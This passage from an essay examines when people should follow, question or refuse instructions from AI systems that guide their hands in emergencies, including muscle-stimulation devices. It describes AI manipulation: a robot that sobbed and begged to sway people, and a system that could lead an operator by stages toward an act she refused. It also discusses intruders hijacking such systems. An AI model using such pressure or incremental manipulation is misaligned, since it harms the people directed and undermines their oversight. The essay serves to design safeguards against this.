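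*AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, cites the Überlingen collision as showing that TCAS must always take precedence over controllers. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), the collision was also part of the reason the current version of TCAS can reverse an advisory partway through an encounter. This helps when one pilot has gone the wrong way.

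In other fields, the human supervisor may deserve priority. If the dispatcher and the system disagree about the cyclist's tourniquet, the passer-by should side with the dispatcher. She needs the rule-writer to tell her which one takes priority before they disagree.

### How often pilots obey

The most detailed measurements come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings to judge responses to 1,176 advisories. They first compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed eight seconds after the advisory, and found that 37.9% complied. This method could count a pilot who was responding correctly as non-compliant, because an aircraft that is descending when it receives an advisory to climb may need more than eight seconds to reach the required speed.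 A second method allowed for a five-second reaction and a normal change of speed, which raised the figure to 55.0%. Another 31.4% were moving in the right direction but too slowly. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend did not exceed 33% by either method.

So pilots often don't follow the rule fully, but they seldom do the opposite of what the advisory says. By the more lenient method, only about 5% of responses to climb or descend advisories went the wrong way. FlightGlobal had reported 33% for all first advisories, based on an earlier analysis, but Michalski and Drozdowski now think the stricter method may count too many responses as wrong-way. The pilots who responded too weakly resemble the people in the mannequin experiment who heard the right instruction but carried it out badly.

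Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. *Game theoretic modeling* lists false alarms among the causes, and pilots may also trust what they see out of the window instead. Whatever the reasons, if trained professionals carry out a legally binding instruction correctly only about half the time, a rule-writer can't assume that telling strangers to always follow the system will produce good first aid.

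Aviation has tried several remedies. The *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots react better in real encounters if they trained with unannounced advisories, which suggests that operators need surprise drills too. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to show airlines their own compliance figures from 2025. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the advisory, and the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre itself. For an operator, the nearest equivalent to the autopilot would be muscle stimulation, which is harder to override.

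### Why obedience makes sense in the cockpit

TCAS has one narrow job and selects from a short list of vertical manoeuvres. The threshold for following an advisory is extremely low because ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board, while following a needless one usually changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet. Even someone who fed TCAS false signals could not make it issue an instruction outside that list.

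Engineers have also tested and revised TCAS since the early 1980s. In simulations that assume pilots respond, it cuts the risk of a collision to about a twentieth. *AIRHILT* notes that TCAS is designed to withhold advisories at low altitude, where they could be dangerous.

In 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, which weakens the argument that pilots should obey in order to coordinate. But a pilot can't tell within five seconds whether the other aircraft has received one, so she has to act as if it has, and she has also practised what to do.

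A general AI model meets few of these conditions. It has no fixed list of instructions, and it may keep giving instructions when the scene is unlike any in its tests. The company may replace the model between one emergency and the next, so the old model's record may not apply to the new one. If two bystanders are using systems from different companies, the systems may have no agreed way to divide the work. The listener may also never have heard the voice before.

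A company could recreate some of these conditions by restricting what its system can say. It could offer a mode that gives only CPR instructions, test that version thoroughly and replace it only after testing the next one. People who had practised with it could then reasonably follow an instruction to start compressions as readily as a pilot follows one to climb. The testing and practice would give them no reason to obey the system outside that mode, for example if it told them to search someone's bag.

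### The soldier and the guide dog

Armies depend on obedience too, but the law limits it. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can use a superior's order as a defense only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

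National courts have tried to explain how obvious the illegality must be. In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they had not heard about. The military court that convicted several officers wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it. After US soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley claimed he had been following an order. A military appeal court considered whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such an order was illegal.

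This is a demanding test, because a soldier who wrongly refuses a lawful order can be punished. For an operator, it would rule out strip-searching a frightened employee or hitting someone who is asleep. But it would not protect the cyclist from the glass under the scarf, since pressing on a wound is lawful. There is also less reason to make refusal so hard for the operator. Unlike an officer, an AI system has no legal authority over the person it directs and can't stand trial for a criminal order, so the operator doesn't owe it the benefit of the doubt.

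Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey for a different reason. A dog learns to walk forward on command, but to refuse if that would take its handler into traffic or over a drop. The handler knows where they are going but can't see these dangers, so the handler relies on the dog to notice them. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot version, in which a blind owner says "go" at a green light but the robot refuses because a driver is about to run a red one. In the roadside case, the AI system gives the instructions, as the handler does, and the operator follows or refuses them, as the dog does.

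The guide dog's standard protects the cyclist well, because the operator stops when she feels glass that the camera has missed. She can do this without knowing any law or understanding the whole treatment. But the standard depends on the good intentions of whoever gives the commands, since a guide dog can't tell that its handler plans to rob the house it is leading him to.

An operator may also sense danger when she should continue, such as when a rib cracks or the patient screams. Guide dogs spend months learning which dangers matter, and whoever writes the operator's rules has to decide some of this for her. A rule for chest compressions could list the signs that should make her stop and state that a cracking rib is not one of them.

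An operator can use both standards, refusing anything that an ordinary person would recognise as a crime and stopping for the dangers on her list. Neither standard covers a harmless-looking step in a harmful plan, so rule-writers also need to consider how someone could misuse each instruction.

### Sorting the instructions

Rule-writers can use the following procedure to decide which instructions to make pre-agreed, which the operator should question, and which to forbid.

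1. **Describe the act exactly.** "Push on the chest of an adult who doesn't respond or breathe normally" is specific enough to test. "Help the casualty" is not.
2. **Consider the worst outcome.** Work out who would bear the harm if the instruction were mistaken or malicious, and whether anyone could undo it. If the harm could be grave and permanent, the instruction can't be pre-agreed.
3. **Look for an independent check.** This means something the operator can see, feel or ask without relying on the system. If the harm could be grave and she has no such check, forbid the instruction.
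4. **Compare the tested record with the follow threshold.** The tests should use the current version of the system and people like the operator.
5. **Weigh the check against the delay.** If waiting would do more harm than the check prevents, make the instruction pre-agreed. Otherwise, tell the operator what to check and what to do if nobody answers.

The worst outcome is considered before the system's record because a good record gives no evidence about what an intruder would do. The amount of testing required also varies. By the earlier rough estimate, an instruction to start compressions needs only about a 5% chance of being right to be worth following. But showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 instructions are wrong would take about 300 trials in a row without an error.

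Harm to bystanders deserves special weight. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a robot's refusal if the order endangered only her, but not if it endangered people nearby, because they can't consent to the risk. The same reason applies when the system gives the orders and a person carries them out.

| Instruction | Tested record | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who bears it | Time available | Independent check | Class |
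|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start compressions on an adult who doesn't respond or breathe normally | Long for dispatchers, mostly simulated for AI | Usually, since ribs heal | The patient, who may gain his life | Seconds | Her own look at his breathing | Pre-agreed |
| Tighten a tourniquet on a bleeding leg | Little for AI | Often, if he reaches hospital soon | The patient | A few minutes | Whether pressure has failed, and the dispatcher's view | Questionable |
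| Cut open a choking man's throat | None with untrained operators | Often not | The patient | Minutes | None she could use | Forbidden |
| Watch a suspect from a distance and describe him to the police | Many false alarms | Mostly, if she reports only what she sees | The suspect | Seconds or minutes | Her own eyes | Pre-agreed |
| Lead someone away from a threatening companion | None known | Usually | The person she leads away, or the operator | Minutes | Asking whether the person wants to leave | Questionable |
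| Hold down a man she has not seen attack anyone | Many false alarms | Not always | The suspect | Seconds | None | Forbidden |

The crime instructions follow the order of severity set out earlier, from watching to striking. The operator agrees in advance to follow instructions to watch, despite their poor record, because a false alarm does little harm. Holding a man down remains forbidden even when there are only seconds to act. If urgency could move an instruction into a more permissive class, an intruder could get a forbidden instruction followed just by claiming there was no time.

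"Forbidden" means that what the system tells the operator is never enough reason for her to act. She can still try to stop a man she sees stabbing someone, because she is relying on what she saw. If a doctor on another line takes over the choking case, she can act because she is following the doctor rather than the system.

Some people will die because the operator refused a forbidden instruction that would have saved them. Whoever writes the rules accepts those deaths to prevent others, and should say so openly. The company that sells the system should not draw up the lists alone, since it may profit from a longer pre-agreed list or protect itself with a longer forbidden one.

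No list can cover everything. Slavkovik and colleagues make the same point about robots, arguing that refusing a fixed set of commands is easy to justify but not very robust. The safest default is to treat any unlisted instruction as questionable and require a check outside the system. That would cover the staff pass, which hardly any first-aid organisation would think to list.

### What a supervisor adds

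A supervisor can make some questionable instructions usable by providing the independent check that the operator lacks. Dispatchers also hear many emergencies, so they can learn how the system tends to behave. If the system's instructions go only to them, as they did in Kashgar, they can screen every instruction before the operator hears it.

These benefits depend on the supervisor having enough time and information. If one dispatcher watches ten operators, and each receives an instruction every ten seconds, the dispatcher has one second for each instruction. A dispatcher who sees only the system's summary of the scene is likely to repeat the system's mistakes.

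The Überlingen collision shows how supervision can fail even when someone is formally assigned to it. The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and part of the system that should have warned him of the danger. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw it and tried to call him, but they couldn't get through.

Even a well-equipped supervisor can lose the ability to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that as a machine does more of the work, the person in charge loses the skill and awareness needed to take over. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and building in pauses at important points. In an emergency, those pauses should come before applying a tourniquet or starting a search, but not before chest compressions.

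A rule-writer can check whether supervision has become a formality by looking at how often supervisors stop an instruction. Suppose tests show that 5% of a system's instructions are wrong, and its supervisors stop 0.5% of all instructions. Even if every instruction they stop is wrong, they catch only one wrong instruction in ten. Drills that include deliberately wrong instructions would give a more exact figure. The drills should also measure how long a "stop" takes to reach the operator, since the Kenwood reviewers cancelled their alert within two minutes and the police came anyway.

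### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human protects the system instead of the person.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 both supports the idea and shows its limits. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while the car was driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly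 to blame, but she had not chosen the software or the braking setup.

An operator is even more exposed to blame than a safety driver, because witnesses see her hands do the harm. A fair rule would match her blame to her discretion. If she correctly carries out a pre-agreed instruction, the people who approved it should answer for the result. She should answer for skipping a check she had time to make, or for following an instruction she knew was forbidden. The company should answer for bad instructions of every class. This is a proposal for how to write the rules, and it does not bind courts.

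Aviation already applies part of this principle by transferring responsibility along with control. Under the CAA rule, once a pilot departs from a clearance to follow a TCAS advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the pilot has returned to the clearance and the controller has acknowledged it. After the Überlingen collision, it took years for anyone besides the controller to be held responsible. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller in 2004. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic company of negligent manslaughter.

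Matching blame to discretion has two weaknesses. An operator might keep following a pre-agreed instruction after an obvious sign to stop, then say she was only doing what the rules allowed. Her protection should end if she ignores one of the listed signs. A company could also call every instruction "advice", giving the operator full discretion on paper and all the blame. To prevent that, a court or an investigator should consider what she could actually have done in the seconds she had, given what she could see and what she knew.

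### What the EU's AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and stop the system with a button or something similar.

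The Act classes systems that triage emergency calls or dispatch ambulances as high-risk. It has no equally specific provision for a system that directs a bystander's hands, though such a system might qualify on other grounds, for example as a medical device. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A passer-by may have none of these, and no organisation has assigned her that role. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

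Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. This would stop a lone guard with an earpiece from seizing a man because of a match. But the wrongful arrests suggest that the second person adds little by comparing the same photographs again, and should check something else.

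### Systems that refuse to act unlawfully

An AI system could also refuse to give an unlawful instruction. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings follow core parts of the law even when their users tell them not to. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves the user. The authors would impose legal duties on the agents without making them legal persons. They argue that this is feasible because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

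The article is about agents that work on computers for a user, and its strongest case concerns agents that exercise government power. An instructing system with the same design would refuse to use a person to carry out an assault or a theft. It might detect a plan that the operator can't, because it has information about the purpose of all ten steps and she sees only one. The design would also help where the system itself has formed a harmful plan and no person is guilty of the crime.

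However, the operator still needs her forbidden list even if the system is restricted to lawful instructions, because it can misread a scene. If it mistakes a crisp packet for a gun, it may classify an instruction to call armed police as lawful. An intruder could also remove the restriction or feed the system false information.

Emergencies can also make it right to break a minor law. *Law-Following AI* does not require obedience to every law and would let agents take some legal risks. Slavkovik and colleagues go further and would let a user who understands the violation and accepts liability override a robot's refusal to do something illegal. In one of their examples, a passenger makes a robot taxi do an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. An instructing system could likewise tell an operator to break a locked cabinet to get a defibrillator. But if the system refused to tell her to break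 into a house, she should not be able to override the refusal by accepting liability, because the people inside have not agreed to the risk.

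## How to question, pause or refuse an instruction

An operator who doubts an instruction should already know how to object, because an emergency leaves no time to work it out. Airline crews have faced a similar problem. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew mentioned the falling fuel level but didn't press the point, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US accident investigators recommended teaching junior crew to be more assertive and captains to involve their crews more.

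Many crews now learn a graded challenge, which starts mildly and becomes firmer if nothing changes. In a version by the former airline captain Robert Besco, a co-pilot first asks about the plan, then points out what looks wrong, then says the plan is unsuitable, and finally gives an emergency warning. If the captain still doesn't respond, the co-pilot may have to take the controls. An operator whose AI system only talks can just keep her hands still, because the system can't act without her.

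### Six steps in about 18 seconds

The table adapts the graded challenge to the cyclist's case. The system has told the operator to drag him to the pavement, although a parked bus is shielding them.

| Step | What she says | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the instruction | "You want me to drag him to the pavement." | 3 |
| 2. Say what conflicts with it | "There's a bus across the lane, shielding us." | 3 |
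| 3. Ask one question | "Is there any danger besides the traffic?" | 7, including the answer |
| 4. Offer a safer action | "I'll stay here and watch the road." | 3 |
| 5. Refuse | "No, I'm not moving him." | 2 |
| 6. Continue the help that nobody disputes | "I'm still pressing on the wound." | 0, because she never stopped |

The times are estimates, based on normal talking speed and a four-second answer. She can stop at whichever step settles the matter. Repeating the instruction may reveal that she misheard it, and mentioning the bus may lead the system to withdraw the instruction. If she needs to look around first, she can say "wait", which takes a second.

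The person should ask a question whose answer could change her mind. "Are you sure?" is a poor choice, because a mistaken or dishonest system can say yes as easily as a reliable one. An answer such as "There's petrol running towards you" is more useful, because she can look down and check.

She should normally ask only one question, because later ones tend to add less. The simulation in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) assumes that each time a robot asks for clarification, the typical error in its estimate of the risk halves. The first question removes half the original error, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, but each takes time. Real answers won't reduce error so regularly. People may rarely ask too many questions anyway, since those in the mannequin experiment hardly asked any.

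She doesn't need all six steps for every instruction. She should carry out a pre-agreed instruction at once unless she sees one of its listed signs to stop, and she should refuse a forbidden one without discussing it.

### One useful challenge and one harmful one

Suppose a man is lying at the foot of a ladder, and the system tells the operator to take his arm and pull him clear. "You want me to pull him by the arm," she says. "There's a cable under his hand, and it runs into the wall. Can you see it?" The system says that his sleeve is hiding the cable from the camera, and tells her not to touch him and to switch off the power. She shouts to a colleague, who turns it off at the fuse box while she calls an ambulance. The challenge takes about ten seconds and may have saved her from an electric shock.

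Suppose a woman has collapsed in a shop and doesn't respond. The system tells the operator to start chest compressions. "You want me to push on her chest," the operator says. "But she's breathing. I just heard her. Shouldn't I put her on her side?" The system replies that the sound was only a gasp and asks the operator to watch the woman's chest. The operator watches for ten seconds, sees one more gasp, and starts pushing.

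Although the operator's objection was reasonable and the system answered it well, this challenge delayed the compressions by about 20 seconds. At the earlier estimate of 10% a minute, the woman lost about 3% of her remaining chance of survival. The challenge did more harm than the argument about the bus because the operator had no undisputed help to continue giving in the meantime.

She could have avoided most of the delay by asking while she pushed. Acting before asking makes sense when a wrong instruction would do little harm and she can stop as soon as she learns it is wrong. Training could also teach her that occasional gasps don't count as normal breathing.

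### Whether training makes people speak up

In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of this kind of crew training. They found that it generally changed crews' behaviour as intended, but couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

Hospitals have borrowed the method, with mixed results in studies of doctors. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, under which people raise a concern again if the first attempt gets no proper answer. After the lesson, the trainees challenged senior colleagues more often and more effectively in simulated operations. But in a randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues (2016), a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference among fully qualified anaesthetists.

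The trainees had just practised in one simulation and discussed it with an instructor, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The experienced doctors may also have had firmer habits. Either explanation suggests that an operator should rehearse saying "no" aloud to a system, not just read the six steps.

Challenging a machine may be easier for a passer-by than challenging a surgeon is for an anaesthetist, because the machine can't damage the passer-by's career. But the passer-by may not know enough medicine to recognise a mistake, whereas an anaesthetist usually does. Trainers would therefore need to measure whether passers-by challenge wrong instructions more often than right ones.

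### Briggs and Scheutz's conditions in reverse

Roboticists have studied the reverse case, in which a person instructs a machine. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz presented early work on a robot that could reject a person's order and explain why. They borrowed from linguistics the idea of felicity conditions, the circumstances that determine whether someone can and should do as asked. Their robot checks its knowledge, physical ability, priorities and timing, its social obligation to the person, and whether the act is permissible.

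Most of these checks become useful questions when the machine gives the orders.

| Condition | What the robot checks | What the operator can ask the system | Does it survive the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | "What have you seen that makes this necessary?" | Yes, if she can check the answer |
| Ability | Am I physically able to do it? | "Can you see his left side?" | Yes, as a question about the camera |
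| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "What happens if I wait a minute?" | Partly, because the system may not know who else needs her |
| Role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to obey this person? | "Who else can confirm this?" | No, so she asks for a human source instead |
| Permissibility | Would it break a rule? | "Who could this hurt?" | Only in part, because she must judge the answer herself |

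The reversal changes the question about ability the most. The operator already knows whether she can lift a man, so she should tell the system instead of asking it. But she doesn't know whether the system can see enough to direct her.

A passer-by has no obligation to follow the system because it has no authority over them. An employer could tell its guards to follow the system, but their duty would then be to the employer, and it would not include committing a crime.

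Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the five conditions don't account for an order interrupting the robot's own schedule. An order can also interrupt an operator's work. If the system tells her to fetch a blanket while she is holding open the airway of a second casualty outside the camera's view, she should ask herself what she would have to stop doing.

Permissibility needs the most care. In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman describes an act as acceptable if the robot doesn't know that it is dangerous. An operator using that rule would carry a stolen staff pass to a side door, because carrying a pass isn't dangerous in itself.

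Briggs and Scheutz's Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* describes a person telling a small humanoid robot to walk forward at the edge of a table. The robot refused because its sensors detected no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into their hands. Because the robot had explained its refusal, the person knew what assurance to give, which is why Ackerman considers reasons so important. But the robot couldn't tell whether the promise was honest, and Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have let it fall.

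An operator can make the mistake of dropping an objection because the system gives her an assurance she can't check. If she refuses to climb down onto a railway line and the system says it has stopped the trains, she should stay on the platform until the station staff confirm it.

### What the system should do when she refuses

A well-designed system should give its reason once, say how uncertain it is, offer a less drastic step and bring in another person. If the operator refuses to tie her belt round the cyclist's thigh, it could say: "Pressing isn't stopping the bleeding. I can't see how deep the wound is. Keep pressing, and I'll ask the dispatcher about a tourniquet." Saying this takes about ten seconds and leaves the decision with her.

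If the operator refuses an instruction, the system's reason for it should refer to something she can see or feel, such as blood still running between her fingers. Repeating the reason adds no evidence, so the system should raise the matter again only if something changes. Slavkovik and colleagues, who think a machine should always justify its own refusals, note that a dispute over norms needs a rule for when it ends. For an operator, the simplest rule is that the dispute ends when she says "no" a second time.

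The system should describe its uncertainty in words that help her decide what to check. For example, it should say "I can't see the wound", so that she knows to look, rather than "I'm 70% sure", which doesn't tell her where the problem is. Any lesser step it offers also needs to be useful in itself. If the system offered one only to get her started, it could lead her in stages towards the act she refused, much as the caller did in the restaurant hoaxes.

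When the system brings in a dispatcher, the operator should explain her objection herself. The system may have misunderstood it, and an intruder could misreport it.

Research on how robots should refuse offers some guidance on wording. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked people to rate a robot's replies to unsafe requests. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to lift a crate that is too heavy. In a constructive refusal, the robot says it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. In an empathic refusal, it says it is worried about hurting itself or others. People rated the constructive refusals safest and most trustworthy, and the empathic ones most empathic.

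The fourth step of the operator's challenge is already constructive, because she offers to stay and watch the road. A similar reply may suit a system whose instruction she has refused, such as "Then don't move him, but keep watching the traffic." The evidence for this is indirect, because people rated written scenarios in which the robot refused, and in earlier experiments people's trust was a poor guide to how well they performed. A calm, constructive reply from a system that is wrong could also make its next instruction harder to question.

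An experiment that Briggs and Scheutz also describe in Scientific American gives more direct evidence that machines shouldn't apply emotional pressure. People had to tell a robot to knock down three towers of cans, including one that it said it had built. With one group, the robot obeyed at once, and everyone had it knock down its own tower. With the other, it protested that it had worked hard on the tower, then knelt, made a sobbing noise and begged. Twelve of the 23 people in that group left the tower standing.

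The robot's protests gave people no practical reason to spare the cans. A system that sobbed or begged might be just as effective at getting an operator to do something harmful. An AI system shouldn't raise its voice, accuse the operator of cowardice or tell her that anyone decent would obey.

Some facts will put pressure on her however calmly the system states them. "He may die if the bleeding continues" could be what she needs to know, so such statements shouldn't be banned. The system can say it once, with the evidence. Someone will sometimes die because of this restraint, since an operator who wrongly refuses might have given in to more pressure. But an intruder or a mistaken system could use the same pressure to make her comply, and she would have no way to tell the difference.

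### How AI systems turn instructions into movement

All of this assumes that the operator has time to answer. With electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), the system can start the movement itself.

Human Operator is a prototype from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gives an AI model brief control of a person's hand. Min's *What if AI could move your hand?* reports that students built it at a 48-hour hackathon and demonstrated it making people wave, play piano notes and form an "OK" sign. Human Operator's *We gave AI a body* describes how it works. The user says what she wants, and a camera on her head captures the scene. A model that interprets both language and images selects a movement. An Arduino circuit board and a set of relays (electrically operated switches) then turn that choice into pulses that bend her fingers or wrist.

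The project's pages describe no stop control, though the device may have one. *Human Operator* (He, Danry and colleagues) warns that the system is neither a medical device nor a consumer product. It also warns that electrical muscle stimulation can be dangerous if misused and requires informed consent.

*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago, describes a more elaborate system in detail. In one example, a traveller can't open an unfamiliar window. She says "EMS, help me", and the system collects her location, the position of her body and a picture from her glasses. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, first writes a short description of how to open the window. It then turns the description into movements and matches each one to a muscle stimulation that the equipment can produce.

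A separate program with fixed rules checks the result against the limits of human joints. If the plan would bend her wrist by 45 degrees but the wrist can bend only 14, the program can assign the other 31 to her elbow. The system tells her which parts of her body it will move and waits for her to say "EMS, continue". After each movement, it takes another picture to determine whether to repeat the step or go on.

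The user can interrupt the electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) by saying "EMS stop" or "pause", or by pushing against the movement, which body sensors detect. The current also stops if a joint hasn't moved for three seconds. The user can choose a weaker setting that nudges her, or one that she only feels on her skin. The skin-only setting is more like a spoken command, because she still has to make the movement herself.

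This arrangement gives her a real chance to refuse, but the wording she confirms, "I will move fingers and arm", leaves out what the movement will do to anyone else. The same arm movement could push open a door or push a man down the stairs. In an emergency, the system should state the result before she agrees, for example "I'll move your hand to press on his wound".

Ho and colleagues tested how people cope when the stimulation is wrong. Twelve participants each tried six tasks, such as opening a pill bottle or using a disposable camera. Five of the tasks began with a deliberate error, such as shaking the participant's left hand when the spray can was in the right hand. Participants still succeeded in 90% of those trials, usually after telling the system to think again.

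That is much better than people did when a machine gave them wrong advice about pictures or physics. The participants could see that the bottle hadn't opened, and they had time to try again. One said the body's intuitions made errors easy to notice. But four participants found a purpose for movements that the researchers had meant to be meaningless. One thought a pointless elbow movement was showing them how to look through the camera's viewfinder. An operator could similarly invent a harmless reason for a harmful movement.

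In the study, an experimenter listened for the commands and pressed the keys, to keep speech-recognition errors from affecting the results. The study therefore didn't test whether "EMS stop" works in a noisy street.

The system is also badly suited to emergencies for now. It took an average of 23.6 seconds to generate a plan. If a bystander waited that long before starting CPR, a patient in cardiac arrest would lose about 4% of their remaining chance of survival. The stimulation is often too weak to open a pill bottle, so it is unlikely to push an adult's chest down five centimetres. Pedro Lopes, who leads the laboratory, told the University of Chicago that people can't wear the system in everyday life.

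### Movements that still feel self-made

A person may not notice that a device has started her movement. In *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019), 12 people had to tap a target with their ring finger as soon as it appeared on a screen. Unaided, they took 267 milliseconds on average. The researchers then used electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) to bend the finger at varying moments and asked people to rate each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

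When electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) came as the target appeared, people tapped after about 48 milliseconds, but their average rating of how much they felt they had started the movement themselves was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, later than their normal reaction, the average was 6.81, but EMS no longer made them faster. The useful timing was in between, at 160 milliseconds, when EMS made people about 80 milliseconds faster and they still felt that they had largely started the movement themselves.

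The experiment shows that the feeling of having acted doesn't reliably indicate what started the movement. An operator might sincerely say "I pushed him" when the device had moved first, so a court would need a record of when the current came on. Because the participants already wanted to tap, the experiment doesn't show that a device can make someone do what she has decided against and leave her feeling that it was her choice.

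A spoken challenge is too slow to protect her. The six steps take about 18 seconds, and even saying "stop" takes longer than the whole tap did. If she needs another fifth of a second to notice that the man in front of her is a guard, the device may already have moved her arm.

### Building refusal into the device

A later device, described in *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the decision to move to the user. Its sensors detect the first electrical activity in a muscle as a person begins to move, and the device stimulates the muscle less than a thousandth of a second later. In a study of 12 people who had to press a sensor on some trials and hold back on others, the device made them about 25 milliseconds faster. It is designed to do nothing unless the person begins the movement, so she can refuse by keeping still.

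The disadvantage in an emergency is that the device can only speed up a movement she has already begun, so it can't guide her hands through a technique she doesn't know. A device that can do that has to start some movements itself, so she needs another way to stop them.

One option is a switch that she must keep pressed with her other hand or a foot, like the dead man's handle in a train. The current would stop if she let go, panicked or fainted. The switch should cut the power to the electrodes without going through the AI model, so that an intruder who controls the model can't disable the switch. Chicago's system runs its stop commands in a separate program, which helps if the main one freezes but may not stop someone who has taken over the whole computer.

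The device should also be too weak to overpower her and unable to perform forbidden acts. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, removing unsafe actions from the robot's options eliminated unsafe compliance. A muscle stimulator is harder to restrict this way because its options are movements rather than acts, and straightening an elbow may be either helpful or violent. Allowing EMS only for specific, tested tasks, and never for the use of force, would be safer.

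The operator has to consent before the emergency, when she can try each movement and practise stopping it. She should know which muscles the device can move, how strongly and for which tasks. She should still confirm each use, because agreeing to let the device guide her hands on a bandage doesn't mean agreeing to let it use them to search someone's pockets. She also can't consent on behalf of the person she touches.

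The device should let go whenever its user says "stop", even if she asked it in advance not to. Someone squeamish might ask it to keep her hands on a wound regardless, and that might save a life if she says "stop" only out of panic. But she may also say it because she has felt a shard of glass, and the device can't reliably tell the difference. Once it has let go, the system can ask her to press again.
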